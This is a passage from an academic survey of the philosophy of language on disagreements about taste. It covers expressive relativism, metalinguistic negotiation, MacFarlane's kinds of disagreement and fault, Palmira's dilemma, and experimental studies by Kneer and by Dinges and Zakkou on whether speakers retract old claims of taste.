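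To explain why they still disagree, Expressive-Relativists compare "tasty" with swear words. Someone who says "That damn dog is on the couch" tells us where the dog is and also vents a feeling about it. Similarly, if Yvonne says "The falafel is tasty", she asserts a content that is true or false relative to a judge, and she also expresses a positive attitude. The theory records this attitude as a judge, an object and a polarity, which may be positive, negative or neutral:

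⟨Yvonne, positive, the falafel⟩

If Wendy answers "The falafel is not tasty", she refuses to adopt the positive attitude but doesn't necessarily express a negative one, since she could add "but it's OK". A speaker who uses "tasty" in an if-clause, as in "If the falafel is tasty, I'll have some more", expresses no attitude with the word. On this theory, speakers can also have different attitudes towards different aspects of one object, so they can say without conflict that durian smells disgusting but is tasty.

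The attitude limits which judges a speaker accepts as suitable for assessing the claim. By praising the falafel, Yvonne commits herself to the standpoints from which it is tasty. Wendy rejects those standpoints. Their disagreement consists in this refusal to share a perspective, and each is trying to get the other to judge as she does. Neither has said anything false by her own standard. An onlooker can therefore say "Yvonne and Wendy disagree, but what each believes is true", which MacFarlane's relativism doesn't allow.

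But it is unclear what Wendy refuses. She may only be declining to judge falafel by Yvonne's tastes, but she could do that by saying "I don't like falafel", which nobody would hear as disagreement. Or she may be rejecting Yvonne's standpoint as the wrong one for judging falafel. That would be a real conflict, but then Wendy finds fault with Yvonne after all, and we can ask which of them is right about the standpoint. The same problem arose for Zakkou's contextualism when Hannah and Sarah each claimed to have the better standard for licorice.

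### Negotiating what counts as spicy

People sometimes have a good reason to disagree about a standard, because they need to settle on one. Plunkett and Sundell think that people often have such disagreements without saying so, by using a word in the way they want others to use it. They call such a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation.

Plunkett and Sundell adapt the idea from the linguist Chris Barker. Suppose a visitor to Ana and Ben's village asks what people there call spicy. Ana gives her a spoonful of chili and says "This is spicy". The visitor can already taste how hot the chili is, so what Ana says teaches her how the villagers use the word. Ana has used "spicy" to convey something about the word itself, which Plunkett and Sundell call metalinguistic usage. If the villagers feed much hotter chili to toddlers and call it mild, Ana is wrong and has misinformed the visitor.

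In a negotiation the speakers disagree about how to use the word from now on. One of Plunkett and Sundell's examples, which Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, also discusses, is an exchange in which one person says that a chili is spicy and another denies it. Suppose that the speakers are Ana and Ben, who cooked the chili together and know exactly how many jalapeños went in. Ana's eyes water when she tastes it, while Ben feels only a pleasant warmth, and each can see how the other reacts. They even agree that it scores 5 on a ten-point scale of heat. But Ana uses "spicy" for anything above 3 and Ben for anything above 7:

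- Ana: heat(chili) > 3
- Ben: heat(chili) ≤ 7

Both contents are true, so if we look only at what Ana and Ben literally say, they seem to be talking past each other. Suppose the organisers of the village contest keep dishes labelled "spicy" on a table away from the children. Ana wants the chili on that table and Ben doesn't. By calling it spicy, Ana conveys that the cut-off should be low enough to include it, and Ben's "No, it's not spicy" conveys that it shouldn't. These proposals conflict because the label can't have both cut-offs.

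Ana and Ben can argue about this sensibly. She can point out that many of the children are under five, and he can answer that with a cut-off of 3 nearly every dish would end up on the separate table. If Ana and Ben settle on 4, the organisers can use the new standard to correct anyone who leaves the label off a dish that scores 6. But the organisers would be wrong to say Ben had been mistaken about the chili that morning.

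Plunkett and Sundell use such cases against a common argument in the philosophy of value, that if two people really disagree, they must mean the same thing by their words. R. M. Hare argued this way about "good" in 1952, and Lasersohn did so about "fun" when he rejected contextualism. Plunkett and Sundell reply that disagreement is a conflict between states of mind, which people can express in many ways. David Lewis disagreed with Hegel about how to do philosophy, though the two never exchanged a word. López de Sa similarly separates a disagreement from the dispute in which people voice it. If you love boiled spinach and he dislikes everything about it except the shades of green, you and he disagree before either of you speaks.

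This proposal differs from expressivism over whether speakers literally express the conflict between them. Plunkett and Sundell call a dispute canonical when the things the speakers literally express conflict. These may be contents, one of which entails that the other is false, desires that cannot both be satisfied, or plans that cannot both be carried out. On Gibbard's view, Ana and Ben have a canonical dispute about sardines, because their sentences literally express conflicting states of mind. Their dispute about the chili is not canonical, because what they literally say is compatible and they convey their proposals for "spicy" by how they use the word.

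Stevenson came close to this in a 1938 paper on what he called persuasive definitions, which people use to try to change what a word of praise applies to while keeping its favourable tone. Plunkett and Sundell think he noticed something important, but unlike him they don't make the favourable tone part of the word's meaning, so their proposal can apply to words that carry no obvious praise or blame. In *Non-Epistemic Disagreements*, Landrum considers people who dispute whether the racehorse Secretariat is an athlete although they seem to know everything relevant. He models such disputes with a generalised expressivist semantics, so the two approaches can be combined.

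When people disagree over a word such as "beautiful", they have more to negotiate than a single cut-off. In an example from Bordonaba-Plou's *Metalinguistic Negotiations and Two Senses of Taste* (2021), David and Layla disagree about whether a painting by Mark Rothko is beautiful. They might agree that the criteria are technical expertise, abstraction and innovation, but set different thresholds. David requires 9 out of 10 for expertise and 6 for each of the others, while Layla requires 9 for all three. Or they might disagree about the criteria, if he cares about symmetry and she wants a painting to be provocative. They could discover that their thresholds differ by considering a painting that scores 9, 7 and 8, which only David would call beautiful, but they couldn't use scores to decide whether symmetry matters.

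### Whether people know they are arguing about words

The most common objection to Plunkett and Sundell's analysis is that it implies speakers are often wrong about what they are doing. If asked, Ana and Ben would probably say they were arguing about the chili, not about the word "spicy". People who disagree about a painting would be even less inclined to say they were arguing about the word "beautiful".

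Plunkett and Sundell never claimed that speakers would recognise these disputes as negotiations over a standard. People use "tall" competently without being able to describe how context supplies its cut-off, so they may also negotiate a cut-off without knowing it. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language*, a reply to the philosopher Herman Cappelen, they add that speakers in a negotiation can disagree about other things at the same time, and often care more about those than about the meaning of a word. Ana cares about the children, and she argues about "spicy" because the label determines where the bowl will go. When she denies that she is arguing about a word, she may just be saying what matters to her.

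This is a good reply for the chili, and we can check it by giving Ana and Ben two words, "spicy-3" for anything above 3 and "spicy-7" for anything above 7. They will agree that the chili is spicy-3 but not spicy-7. They then only have to discuss which word should send a bowl to the separate table, and this does seem to be what they were arguing about before. The same test gives a different result for the tin of sardines. Ana and Ben will agree that sardines are tasty by her standard and not by his, but they have no label to write or decision to make. If Ben still insists that sardines aren't tasty, it is hard to say what he is negotiating for.

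In *Illocutionary Disagreement in Faultless Disagreement*, Karczewska (2021) accepts that some people who argue about Brussels sprouts are really deciding what to cook, and that others are negotiating a shared standard. She concentrates on other speakers, who she thinks would reject both descriptions even after reflection, though they know that each of them is judging by their own tastes. Bordonaba Plou (2020) describes disputes that continue after both people have explained their standards, and observes that people rarely resolve them by debating which standard to adopt. In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* (2017), Marques argues that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient to explain persistent disputes about value.

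Real conversations don't always show which description is correct. Bordonaba-Plou compares two discussions on Reddit, both of which he takes to be metalinguistic negotiations. In one, people discussing turkey meat in tacos keep referring to themselves ("feels dry to me") and give their criteria without asking anyone to adopt them. In the other, a cook says that breadcrumbs in meatballs are just filler, and several people try to change her mind. One of them grants that nearly everything in cooking is optional and depends on taste, but still advises her to use breadcrumbs because they improve the flavour. The second discussion shows that people sometimes press others to agree even about food. But nobody in it discusses what "better" should mean, and they are also arguing about whether breadcrumbs hold the meat together and keep it juicy, which the cook could test by making two batches.

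*Contested metalinguistic negotiation* (2023) deals with cases in which the speakers themselves may be unsure what kind of dispute they are having. Two people may agree about Pluto's size and orbit and still disagree about whether it is a planet. One may think they are discussing astronomy, while the other thinks they are choosing a definition. Denying that the argument is about words can therefore be a move in the argument, because it implies that the other person has the facts wrong.

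Rast agrees that some disputes of value are about words, but he thinks that Plunkett and Sundell get the justification backwards when they say that speakers negotiate the best use of a word on the basis of its existing social role. His point has some force in the chili case. The organisers would have good reason to keep very hot food away from small children even if nobody had ever used "spicy" as a warning. The word's existing role explains why Ana and Ben are arguing over that word, but it doesn't determine where the cut-off should be.

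Plunkett and Sundell can concede much of this, because their main claim is modest. They don't hold that every dispute about value is a negotiation. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, they say they can block the quick inference from real disagreement to shared meaning without proving their analysis conclusively. They are bolder about taste. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, a summary of their work, they describe the analysis as "tailor-made" for it, which fits the chili example but not the sardine one.

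Karczewska's own solution for the stubborn cases looks at what people do when they speak. J. L. Austin, who began the study of speech acts, pointed out that people use sentences to warn, promise and apologise as well as to describe. For example, "There is a bull in the field" can be a warning. When Amy says "Brussels sprouts are tasty" and Betty answers "No, they are not tasty at all", Karczewska thinks that Amy is praising the sprouts and Betty is expressing disapproval. Each also says something true about her own tastes, as contextualists hold, so neither is at fault. They disagree because their acts of praise and disapproval conflict.

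This fits Ben better than the idea that he wants to change the meaning of "tasty". It also explains cases in which nobody is praising anything. When Amy and Betty discuss whether a brand of dog food is tasty, they are asserting something about what their dog likes, and one of them is wrong. But Karczewska's view works only if one person's praise conflicts with another's disapproval. One person can't sincerely praise and disapprove of the same taste at once, just as one officer can't coherently order a soldier both to stay and to leave. If two officers give those orders, the orders conflict because the soldier can't obey both. Amy's praise and Betty's disapproval don't require anyone to do anything, unless each woman also wants the other to share her response.

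## Which kind of disagreement, and which kind of fault

The debate over faultless disagreement is partly about words, because philosophers use "disagreement" for several relations between people and "fault" for several failings. MacFarlane therefore asks what kinds of disagreement there are, and which of them occur when Yum calls licorice tasty and Yuk denies it. He thinks it is unhelpful to ask whether disputes of taste are real disagreements.

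### Four kinds of disagreement

MacFarlane is interested in the state of being in disagreement, which doesn't require an argument. The ancient Greeks and Indians disagreed about whether to burn or bury the dead before Herodotus and other travellers told them so. Two people who agree can also argue, if one of them is playing devil's advocate.

The weakest kind is practical noncotenability. Jane likes Bob and Sarah hates him, though they may believe all the same things about him. Jane could not coherently adopt Sarah's attitude without giving up her own. People whose attitudes differ in this way need not be in conflict. If Meg wants to eat only the frosting on a cupcake and Peg wants only the cake underneath, nobody could coherently have both desires, yet Meg and Peg can share the cupcake happily. Stevenson's disagreement in attitude also requires that the two attitudes can't both be satisfied.

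Doxastic noncotenability is the same relation between beliefs. George believes all bankers are rich, and Sally believes Vern is a poor banker, so George can't accept Sally's belief without changing his mind. The relation also covers degrees of confidence. A weather forecaster who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain can't adopt a rival's estimate of 80% and keep her own.

Two beliefs may both be correct even if one person couldn't hold them together. Suppose that "I am eating a sandwich" has a single content that is true for some people and false for others. Andy, who is eating a sandwich, believes this content, and David, who isn't, rejects it. David would have to change his mind to accept it, but neither is mistaken. MacFarlane therefore adds a third kind of disagreement, preclusion of joint accuracy, in which the accuracy of one belief rules out the accuracy of the other. Andy and David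 disagree in this sense if Andy believes at two o'clock that he is eating a sandwich and David believes at three that nobody was eating one an hour earlier.

Relativists think accuracy depends on who is assessing, so they need to distinguish two kinds of disagreement. Two beliefs preclude joint accuracy if no single assessor could find both accurate. They preclude joint reflexive accuracy if they can't both be accurate even when each believer assesses their own belief. Ana's and Ben's conflicting counts of the chairs meet both conditions. According to relativists, Yum's and Yuk's beliefs about licorice meet only the first, because each belief is accurate when assessed by the person who holds it.

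MacFarlane compares the theories by how much disagreement each implies between Yum and Yuk. Simple contextualists and expressivists recognise only practical noncotenability. Nonindexical contextualists also recognise doxastic noncotenability, relativists add preclusion of joint accuracy, and objectivists add preclusion of joint reflexive accuracy. His description of expressivists fits Ayer and Stevenson better than Gibbard, who treats conflicting judgements of taste as inconsistent.

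Some philosophers doubt that all four relations count as disagreement. In *Subjective Disagreement*, Beddor describes Kim, who knows that she is hungry, and Sara, who has just eaten and knows that she isn't. If "I am hungry" has the same content for everybody, their beliefs are doxastically noncotenable, but Beddor thinks it is surely wrong to say that Kim and Sara disagree. This is a problem for nonindexical contextualists, who can find no stronger kind of disagreement between Yum and Yuk. In a review of *Assessment Sensitivity*, Kyriacou objects to MacFarlane's view that the question of which disagreements are genuine is merely terminological. Kyriacou thinks this view is skewed against objectivists, who can explain the most robust kind of disagreement. The review is discussing disputes about what people know, where this objection is stronger than it would be in disputes about the taste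 of licorice.

### Replying with "No" and "That's false"

To decide which kinds of disagreement are present in a dispute of taste, MacFarlane considers what Yuk can naturally say to Yum. We can learn little from the mere fact that they argue, because practical noncotenability is enough to explain it. Yum may want Yuk to like licorice as she does, and she may point out features of it that he has missed. Her remarks work rather like the premises of an argument, except that she is trying to change his taste rather than his beliefs.

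It isn't enough to explain some of Yuk's replies. He can say "No, it's not tasty at all", but MacFarlane thinks "No" would be out of place if Yum had only said that she liked licorice and Yuk replied that he didn't. Yuk can also say "I don't believe that!" or "What you're saying is false!" These replies refer to something Yum has said, so there seems to be a content that she accepts and he rejects. MacFarlane takes this as evidence of doxastic noncotenability.

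The step from there to preclusion of joint accuracy depends on retraction. If Yuk somehow brings Yum to dislike licorice, and she then withdraws her old remark as inaccurate, they have treated the dispute as one in which they could not both be right. MacFarlane thinks disputes of taste are like this, although he calls the matter delicate. Wright's doubts about retraction as evidence for relativism apply to this test too.

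The test using "No" and "That's false" is also less decisive than it looks. MacFarlane himself borrows an example from Torfinn Huvenes in which Pierre says a hypothesis is false and Marie replies, "I disagree, we need to do further testing." Marie may think Pierre is probably right, so she can say "I disagree" without believing anything incompatible with what he said. In *Varieties of Disagreement and Predicates of Taste* (2012), Huvenes argues that the case against contextualism relies on too narrow a conception of disagreement.

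In *On the Insufficiency of Taste Expressivism*, Zouhar finds that "Nuh-uh" and "That's not true" have different uses. Suppose one guest at a party says that a chocolate cake tastes good to her, and another tries it and says "Nuh-uh", adding that it doesn't taste good to him. Zouhar accepts this reply, although on MacFarlane's view "No" should sound wrong here. The second guest is refusing to share the first guest's attitude and showing his own, not denying that she enjoyed the cake.

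In another of Zouhar's examples, a host has baked the cake himself. A guest politely calls it tasty, but she frowned as she ate it, and the host answers, "That's not true. You looked a bit dissatisfied when swallowing it." He is accusing her of lying about her own response, and whether he likes the cake is irrelevant. Zouhar uses the example against expressivists, because the host evidently thinks the guest said something that can be false. The example also raises a difficulty for MacFarlane's test, because a person who answers "That's false" to a claim of taste may be denying that the speaker likes the food, and a simple contextualist would expect the claim to be about exactly that.

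A relativist can answer that the host has adopted the guest's standpoint, as Lasersohn allows people to do. Whose tastes are in question then depends on what follows "That's false". Yuk is judging by his own tastes if he goes on to say that licorice tastes like tar, and by Yum's if he says that she pulled a face. The first reply is still awkward for simple contextualists, but not because of the words "That's false".

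### Four ways of being free of fault

"Faultless" is no clearer than "disagreement". MacFarlane distinguishes four things we might mean by calling a belief or an assertion faultless:

- it is warranted, so the person has good enough grounds for it;
- its content is true;
- it is accurate;
- it does not violate the norms of belief and assertion.

These can be combined with the different kinds of disagreement. The table shows what MacFarlane says about the two kinds that matter most in the debate about taste.

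| What "faultless" means | Doxastic noncotenability | Preclusion of joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both are warranted | Possible, even on objective matters | Possible, even on objective matters |
| Both contents are true | Impossible | Impossible |
| Both are accurate | Possible if nonindexical contextualism is right | Impossible |
| Neither violates a norm | Possible if nonindexical contextualism or relativism is right | Possible if relativism is right |

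Two people can have equally warranted but contradictory beliefs about the age of the earth if one of them has misleading evidence. This happens on any subject, so it doesn't distinguish taste from other subjects. A relativist could still argue that we need relative truth to explain why people treat their own enjoyment as sufficient grounds for calling something tasty.

The second row is impossible because if Yum says that what Yuk believes is true, then by the equivalence schema she must accept that licorice isn't tasty, and she no longer disagrees with him. MacFarlane suspects that many opponents of relativism think relativists are trying to defend this combination. The impossible cell in the third row is ruled out because two beliefs that can't both be accurate aren't both accurate.

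Kölbel's official definition of faultless disagreement is compatible with each of the remaining possibilities. His principle (TR), that it is a mistake to believe what isn't true in one's own perspective, suggests that by "fault" he means the violation of a norm. His condition that one person judges that p and the other that not-p requires only doxastic noncotenability. Nonindexical contextualists can therefore accept faultless disagreement in his sense as easily as relativists can.

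The ambiguity also affects an argument by Mark Richard. Suppose you think Beaufort is a better cheese than Tome, and a friend thinks the reverse. You can say it is true that Beaufort is better, so you must also say that your friend believes something false. Richard concludes that your friend is mistaken and that the disagreement isn't faultless, even if truth is relative. MacFarlane agrees that you must call your friend's belief false, but he denies that your friend has violated any norm. To avoid such misunderstandings, he advises philosophers to stop using "faultless disagreement", a phrase he thinks relativists don't need. Beddor also avoids it, because "faultless" suggests that nobody can be criticised, which is a further claim.

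### Whether your opinion is as good as mine

Dropping the phrase doesn't resolve all of Richard's worries. In *Relativism, Faultlessness and Parity*, Ferrari (2016) imagines Anna and Marco, who have long agreed about sushi. At a new restaurant, Anna finds the sushi delicious and Marco does not. Surprised, they try it again, but neither changes their mind, and they decide that neither of them has to be mistaken.

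A neutral referee could explain this by saying that each of them judges correctly by his or her own standard, but Anna and Marco are not neutral. Wright thinks people in their position want to be able to tell each other "your opinion is just as good as mine" while keeping their own opinions. He calls this parity. Ferrari argues that Richard's argument and a similar one by the philosopher Paul Boghossian do not show that relativists cannot allow for faultlessness, but do put pressure on relativists to explain parity.

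Anna can say Marco's judgement is correct by his standard. Ferrari asks what she should then think of his standard. If she thinks it is worse than hers, she doesn't regard his opinion as equally good. If she thinks it is just as good, she gives full credit to a standard that supports a belief she considers false, and Ferrari doubts that this fits with being fully committed to her own. The second option seems less troubling than he suggests when the judgement is about sushi. Anna may judge by her own palate because it is the one she has, without believing it is better than Marco's.

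Ferrari's other worry is about the word "false". People normally use it to criticise a belief, so if Anna calls Marco's belief false, it is unclear how she can add that he has done nothing wrong. MacFarlane would have to say that when the two norms conflict, the norm of believing what is true by one's own standard takes priority. Ferrari accepts that this may be workable but thinks it needs an argument.

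### Palmira's dilemma

Relativists such as Kölbel have treated faultless disagreement as evidence for their theory. The argument is "exclusionary", as Baker puts it in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, because it is meant to show that only relativists can explain how a dispute can be both faultless and a disagreement. Palmira, in *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, asks what exactly a theory has to explain. In his example, Bob says that aubergines are tasty and Margaret says that they aren't. He thinks that a useful description of the case must not presuppose any of the theories, must present them with a real challenge, and must pick out something distinctive of subjects like taste. He arrives at three requirements:

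- Absolute faultlessness: neither person is at fault from anybody's point of view, so Bob can tell Margaret that they disagree but that what she believes isn't wrong.
- Propositional faultlessness: they are free of fault because what each believes is true, however they came to believe it.
- Propositional disagreement: their disagreement is a relation between contents that can be true or false.

Simple contextualists meet the first two requirements but not the third, since on their view Bob and Margaret believe compatible things about their own tastes. López de Sa's proposal that speakers presuppose shared tastes doesn't help, because it puts the conflict in what Bob and Margaret presuppose and not in the beliefs whose truth makes them faultless.

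Relativists can explain faultlessness in two ways. Lasersohn says Bob and Margaret are faultless because what each believes is true by his or her own standard. But Margaret has to judge Bob's belief by her standard, and by that standard he is at fault, so his faultlessness isn't absolute. Kölbel says they are faultless because each obeys the norm (TR). Everyone can agree that they both obey it, but their faultlessness then consists in obeying a norm, not in the truth of what they believe.

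Palmira finds the same gap in a realist proposal by Karl Schafer. Suppose Bill enjoys Kandinsky's *Compositions* and Annie doesn't. Schafer thinks a norm requires people to base their aesthetic beliefs on their own responses, so Bill and Annie can both follow it. But one of them still believes something false, which the second requirement rules out.

We could weaken the requirements, but Palmira argues that faultless disagreement then stops being useful as evidence. If we say that people are faultless only relative to a standard, we have assumed relativism. If we have independent reasons to accept relativism, we don't need faultless disagreement to support it. If we adopt Schafer's idea that a person is faultless when she follows a good norm for forming beliefs, faultless disagreement isn't specific to taste. Palmira imagines two people looking out at a courtyard. A demon has secretly tampered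 with one woman's perception, so she denies that there is a tree. She follows a good norm by trusting her eyes, so she is as faultless as Annie.

Kölbel's norm distinguishes disputes about taste from disputes about trees, but Palmira doubts that people call a dispute faultless because they think everyone has complied with such a norm. Dugas (2018), in *Relativism, Faultlessness, and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, also argues that Kölbel's sense of faultlessness conflicts with the intuitive one. The last option is that Bob and Margaret disagree only in their likes and dislikes. Because likes and dislikes can't be false, it is trivial that neither person is at fault, and this is consistent with any of the theories.

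Palmira argues that faultless disagreement counts against contextualism, relativism and realism alike on the strong description, but gives us little reason to prefer any one of them on the weaker descriptions. He thinks it would be rash to reject all three theories for this reason, and concludes that philosophers should attach much less importance to faultless disagreement.

The strong description may require something that no theory could provide. If Bob's and Margaret's beliefs were both true from everybody's point of view, everybody would have to accept that aubergines are tasty and that they are not. Failing to make sense of that isn't a defect in a theory. Nonindexical contextualists come closest, since they can say that Bob and Margaret accept contradictory contents and that everyone should count both beliefs as accurate. Palmira groups them with relativists and doesn't consider this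 combination separately. Its weakness, as Beddor's example shows, is that Kim and Sara would disagree in the same sense about being hungry.

The other half of the dilemma is less secure. The demon's victim would change her mind about the tree if she learned about the demon, but Margaret can know everything about how aubergines taste to her and to Bob and still deny that they are tasty. We could describe the phenomenon as a difference of opinion that remains when both people know all the relevant facts about the food and about each other's responses. This distinguishes the taste case from the tree case without assuming relativism. It is awkward for objectivists, but it doesn't help us choose between contextualism, relativism and expressivism, because all three predict such differences. Beddor reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that whether we count people as disagreeing depends partly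 on whether the sentences we use to describe their beliefs are inconsistent, and that contextualists and relativists can both accept this.

In deciding when to correct somebody, the important question is whether the disagreement gives either person a reason to think again, as conflicting counts of the chairs do. In *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* (2014), Carter points out that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either person to revise a belief, and he therefore doubts that relativists have preserved disagreement at all. Yet Anna and Marco were sensible to try the sushi again, because they had agreed so often that they could reasonably suspect one of them had misjudged it by their shared standard. Yum, who knows that Yuk has always hated licorice, has no such reason to try another piece.

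## What experiments show about ordinary speakers

MacFarlane recalls telling his mother as a child that fish sticks were tasty. He has since tried a wider range of foods and no longer thinks so, and he says he would take the remark back if reminded of it. Raffman says she would have no inclination to retract in such a case. Both are competent English speakers reporting what they would naturally say, so another philosopher's intuition is unlikely to settle the matter. Experimenters have instead put similar cases to people who have no theory to defend.

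### What each theory predicts

Suppose Yum used to like licorice but no longer does, while Yuk has always hated it. An experimenter could ask whether Yum and Yuk were both right when they argued about it, whether Yum's old claim was true, and whether she has to take it back. The table gives the answers each theory predicts Yum would give now that her tastes have changed.

| | Were both right? | Was the old claim true? | Must she take it back? |
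|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | No | No, if she now believes licorice isn't tasty | Yes, for the same reason |
| Simple contextualism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nonindexical contextualism | Yes, if "right" means accurate | No, though it was accurate | No |
| MacFarlane's relativism | No, only Yuk was | No | Yes |
| Expressivism | Yes, if she tolerates both tastes | No, because she no longer shares the attitude | The theory doesn't say |

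Only simple contextualists expect Yum to call her old claim true. Asking her whether it was true therefore mainly tests whether her standard was part of what she said. It can't distinguish relativism from nonindexical contextualism.

Even this test relies on assumptions about the words in the question. Dinges and Zakkou (2020) state them in *A Direction Effect on Taste Predicates*: "what I said" refers to the content of the earlier assertion, and "was true" takes us back to the earlier time without changing the standard. Let t₁ be the time when Yum praised licorice, s₁ her tastes then, and s₂ her tastes now.

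- For a contextualist, she said that licorice is tasty by s₁. At t₁ it was tasty by s₁, so what she said was true.
- For a relativist, she said just that licorice is tasty. We check this at t₁ but by s₂, and by s₂ the licorice of that time was not tasty, so what she said was false.

The second result depends on treating the standard as separate from the person. Lasersohn's theory uses a judge instead. Yum liked licorice at t₁, so her claim is true when evaluated at t₁ with her as the judge. Dinges and Zakkou note that relativists who use a judge therefore have a hard time explaining why anybody would call the old claim false. If most people call it true, that is a problem for MacFarlane but not for Lasersohn.

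### Fish sticks, sandcastles and salmon

Kneer (2021), in *Predicates of personal taste*, turned MacFarlane's anecdote into a story about John, who loves fish sticks at age five and tells his sister Sally that they are delicious. Twenty years later, Sally asks whether he still likes them, and he says he doesn't. Some participants read that Sally replies, "So what you said back when you were five was false." Others read that she tells John he is required to take it back. Both groups rated their agreement with Sally from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). In a second story, John says building sandcastles is great fun and later loses interest in it.

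Kneer recruited 241 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He kept the 164 native English speakers who passed an attention check and didn't rush. On average they rated the claim that John had said something false at 2.24 for fish sticks and 2.21 for sandcastles. They rated the claim that he had to take it back at 2.77 and 2.34. All four averages are well below the scale's midpoint of 4.

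A relativist might reply that nobody is bound by a remark from twenty years ago, so Kneer wrote a third story, in which Ben calls salmon delicious at his birthday dinner and stops liking it within a few weeks. The 87 participants disagreed just as strongly with the claims that his remark was false (average 2.41) and that he had to retract it (average 2.51).

Kneer also wanted to compare these answers with answers to cases on which contextualists and relativists agree. He therefore gave 297 participants the same three stories with different histories. In one version the speaker liked the food or activity throughout, and in another he had never liked it but praised it anyway. These are the average ratings over all three stories:

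| The speaker's tastes | "What you said was false" | "You are required to take it back" |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it then, likes it now | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Liked it then, dislikes it now | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| Disliked it then, dislikes it now | 5.96 | 4.25 |

Participants were quite willing to call a claim of taste false when the speaker had never liked the thing in question. When the speaker had liked it but later stopped, participants answered almost as if his taste had not changed.

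The comparison also addresses a complication in this test of relativism, which is that participants are assessors too. Under MacFarlane's theory, assessors should use their own tastes, so someone who loves fish sticks should deny that John's claim was false, however John's tastes have changed. That person should also deny it when John hated fish sticks all along. The jump from 1.72 to 5.96 shows that participants took into account what John liked when he spoke. This is also awkward for objectivists, since John's childhood tastes shouldn't determine whether fish sticks are delicious.

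The third row has a weakness, though, because participants may have meant that the boy misrepresented his own reaction. A boy who hates fish sticks and calls them delicious is probably being polite or lying. Zouhar's host meant this kind of misrepresentation when he said "That's not true" to the guest who had frowned at his cake. Sally also asks John whether he still *likes* fish sticks, which may have encouraged participants to take his old remark as a report of what he liked.

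In MacFarlane's story, his palate had broadened, and he says he thinks he was wrong about fish sticks. Kneer's story leaves out this important detail: John's tastes change, but nothing suggests that he has become a better judge. Hume would expect people to treat these cases differently. A wine drinker who has spent ten years learning about Burgundy may well say that the sweet wine she loved as a student was never any good, but we can't tell from Kneer's results whether other people would find it acceptable for her to say so.

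### What people would say about bubblegum

Dinges and Zakkou worried that participants who are asked what a speaker is "required" or "permitted" to say might think about manners or morals rather than the rules of language. They asked people to predict their own replies instead. Participants imagined trying a new bubblegum called Yumble, disliking it, and telling their friend Paul "Yumble isn't tasty". A few weeks later they have come to like it, and Paul sees them taking a pack from the shelf and reminds them of what they said. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to give each of two replies:

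- "What I said was false. Yumble is tasty."
- "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty."

Other participants imagined the reverse, in which they first liked Yumble and later went off it.

Overall, the 289 participants did not clearly favour either reply. Those who had come to like Yumble gave the "false" reply an average of 54 and the "true" reply 38. Those who had gone off it gave "true" 47 and "false" 43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A typical participant rated one reply more than 50 points above the other, so the middling averages don't reflect indecision. Ordinary speakers seem to be as divided as MacFarlane and Raffman are.

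Dinges and Zakkou call this the even split. People were also more likely to say "false" if they had disliked the gum at first, which Dinges and Zakkou call the direction effect. To test whether the results arose because people find "isn't tasty" harder to process, they repeated the experiment with 251 people, using the phrases "tastes good" and "tastes bad". Both patterns remained.

Their third experiment, with 252 people, matters most for contextualism. It replaced "Yumble is tasty" with "I find Yumble tasty", and changed the negative versions to match. Participants now clearly preferred the "true" reply whichever way their tastes had changed. So they understood the task, and they could comfortably stand by an old report of their own tastes while reporting new ones. If "Yumble isn't tasty" had simply meant "I don't find Yumble tasty", participants in the first experiment should have answered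 the same way.

To explain the even split, Dinges and Zakkou propose that "tasty" is ambiguous, a view they call hybrid relativism. On one reading the speaker reports what is tasty by her own standard, and on the other she makes the kind of claim that relativists describe. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, Ben wants to buy Ann a gift and asks for her favourite treat. She says "Licorice is tasty". If Ben objects that it isn't, Ann can reasonably answer that she was only saying she likes it. But if she had said it out of the blue, she could also have answered "Yes, it is". The Yumble story doesn't specify a reading, so some participants choose the first and others the second.

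One proposed explanation of the direction effect is that we tend to assume the worst when a remark could be more or less negative. If somebody says "It wasn't the best talk I ever heard", we assume the talk was bad. On the relativist reading, a person who says "Yumble isn't tasty" invites Paul to agree, which he can properly do only if he dislikes Yumble too. This is harsher than reporting a personal dislike, so people lean towards the relativist reading and later call the remark false. With "Yumble is tasty", the personal report is the less flattering reading, so people lean towards that one and later call the remark true.

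This theory is elaborate for such a small effect, and it doesn't fit all of Dinges and Zakkou's results. A reviewer had suggested that one piece of gum isn't enough to know whether you like it, so 259 more people were told that they had tried Yumble many times under normal conditions. People who had gone off Yumble now favoured "true" by an average of 53 to 32, while people who had come to like it gave each reply an average of 43. Dinges and Zakkou admit that this is puzzling.

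### Changing the reply

Kneer (2022), in *Contextualism Versus Relativism*, blames the even split on the wording. He thinks that "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty" sounds confused, because the second sentence seems to take back the first. He ran the bubblegum story three more times, with replies he thought a contextualist would be happier to give.

The first rerun, with 239 participants, kept the relativist reply but changed the contextualist one to "What I said was true. At the time I didn't find Yumble tasty." Participants rated their likelihood of giving the contextualist reply above 80 out of 100, and the relativist one below 25. In the second, 145 people had to choose one of these replies or "neither". More than three in four chose the contextualist reply, and fewer than one in ten chose the relativist one. In the third, with 182 people, both replies mentioned the speaker's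 old and new tastes, and the contextualist reply again scored above 75.

These differences are large, and the relativist reply lost half its support even though only the other reply had changed. But the word "Still" can't fully explain the even split, because Dinges and Zakkou also used it in their third experiment, where people had no trouble with it. Kneer also did more than remove a confusing phrase. "At the time I didn't find Yumble tasty" is plainly true on every theory and gives Paul the information he wants, so people may have chosen it because it was more helpful. In the third rerun, even the relativist reply includes the claim that Yumble wasn't tasty "to me" at the time, which is odd to add after calling your old remark false.

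Kneer dismisses the direction effect because it was absent from one of his reruns and, he says, was reversed in another. Yet as he describes the forced choice, people picked "true" more often after going from liking to disliking and "false" more often after the reverse change, which is what Dinges and Zakkou found. In his third rerun, the preference for "true" was again larger after a change from liking to disliking. There may be a small effect, whether or not Dinges and Zakkou explain it correctly.

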